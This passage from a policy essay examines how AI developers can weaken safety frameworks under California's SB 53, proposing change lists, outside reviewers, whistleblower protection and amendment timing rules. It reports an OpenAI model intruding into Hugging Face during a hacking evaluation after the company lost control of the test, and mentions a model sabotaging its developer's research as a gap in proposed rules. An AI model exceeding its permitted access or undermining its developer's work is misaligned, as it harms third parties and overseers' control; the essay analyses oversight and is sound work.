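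SB 53 lets California enforce a company's voluntary promise, but the company can still change that promise. Suppose a company writes in its framework that it "will stop" training if a model reaches a threshold. As a model gets close, the company changes this to "will consider stopping", publishes the new version on time and explains that a rigid rule no longer suits the technology. It has complied with the law, and the state can now enforce only the weaker promise. Because the law allows 30 days to publish a change, the company may even be able to release a model under the new rule before the public has read it.

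Lawmakers had some reason to leave companies free to loosen their commitments. A company that could never loosen a commitment would promise as little as possible, and some early commitments were probably wrong. Making rules hard to change also preserves bad ones, as Hungary's 35 protected areas of law show. The weakness of the present rules is that an overseer may not even learn which commitments have changed. Zhu argues that a general description of a group of changes satisfies both regimes, even though readers must then find the individual changes themselves.

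### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Companies already have both versions, so this would take them little effort. The AI Office could start comparing each version with the last without a new law, because it receives every update from companies that have signed the code.

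Zhu tested what a redline adds by tracing the changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's framework. Five of the framework's 61 commitments changed materially. The redline marked all five, while the changelog and version history together did not clearly identify two of them. However, the redline did not show whether two of the changes strengthened or weakened the policy, and important edits can be hard to find among punctuation corrections in a long redline. Readers therefore need a list of the material changes as well as a redline.

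The list should also cover commitments that move elsewhere. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments to a separate compliance document, but did not connect the two documents when it explained the revision. Someone who read only the policy would have thought the commitments had disappeared. The list should include new interpretations for a similar reason. OpenAI explained its narrow reading of the misalignment clause in a model's system card, where someone following changes to the framework might never have looked.

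SB 53 refers to a "material modification" without defining it, so companies and regulators could disagree about which changes to list. Zhu's definition at least seems workable, since different AI models applied it consistently. Zhu also warns that companies could comply in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the ones that matter.

A list of only the latest changes could still let a series of small cuts pass, because readers would compare each version only with the one before. A running list of every change since the first version would address this more directly, and a company would only have to add to it with each revision. The list would also help auditors, because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every earlier unannounced change as the starting point.

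Anthropic announced that it was dropping its unilateral promise to pause, and no outside body had the power to prevent it. A list makes such decisions easier to find and criticise, but stopping them requires somebody else with the power to act.

### Outside reviewers, staff and the timing of amendments

An outside reviewer can examine how a company applies its rules, which can't be done by comparing texts. The best example so far is METR's published disagreement with part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted its findings was essential, because a review is not a check on a company that can quietly suppress it. Someone other than management should choose the reviewer, because a firm that depends on the company for its next contract is in much the same position as a judge whose term the government can shorten. Anthropic partly meets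 this condition, since its Trust now approves the company's choice of reviewers.

Employees know things that reviewers may not think to ask about, such as who dismissed an alert and why. In several of the countries Kaufman studied, leaders lost when their own side split, and staff who speak up could play a similar role. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious risks. Protection that covered only reports of a broken rule would be much less useful, because a company could lawfully weaken the rule and then do what it used to prohibit.

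The remaining proposal is for a law or framework to prevent looser rules from taking effect in the middle of a launch. It could require each model to be judged under the rules in force when its testing began, while letting stricter rules apply at once. Under that rule, the older version of Anthropic's security standard would still have covered the first model that needed it in May 2025. A fixed waiting period would work less well because frequent releases leave little time between launches.

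The cautious way to handle a change that strengthens a framework in one respect and weakens it in another is to treat it as a loosening. If a company discovered that an old rule was harmful, an outside reviewer could approve an exception. These rules would not have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment, because the company gave it up for future models as well. They would only have stopped the company from changing the commitment for a model it was already testing.

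### Enforcement so far

On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The letter mentions neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and California's attorney general did not sign it. States can evidently threaten action over the harm a model causes without first deciding whether its developer broke its own rules, so such action is harder for a company to avoid by editing its framework.

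The letter asked OpenAI to preserve its records, including any internal complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. These records could show whether an internal critic had warned the company and whether anyone had listened. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not take action against staff for protected whistleblowing.

Their last request was that OpenAI stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. OpenAI had plainly lost control of one such test, but this request is harder to defend because the company's framework also relies on these tests to find out whether a model has become dangerous. A long halt could have delayed the assessment that led OpenAI to restrict Astra. The letter threatened legal action, but no court had ordered OpenAI to comply.

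OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on its own initiative, and SB 53 played no part. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that the intrusion fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law generally requires companies to report within 15 days if unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over it, leads to injury or damage, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

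On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and to require better security throughout development. OpenAI defined an incident narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research, although the stronger security rules might help with that.

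Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" around established developers, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI can afford the staff and monitoring, while younger companies may struggle. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it was asking for fewer state requirements. Amodei's call for new laws in November 2026 raises the same suspicion of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition.

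How strong this objection is depends on the rule and who has to follow it. SB 53's framework requirement already exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, so the moat is a serious worry mainly if lawmakers lower that threshold. Monitoring is expensive, but listing the changes to a document costs almost nothing and would do little to keep out competitors. OpenAI's request, as Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez report it, did not include such a list or any other limit on how companies revise their frameworks.
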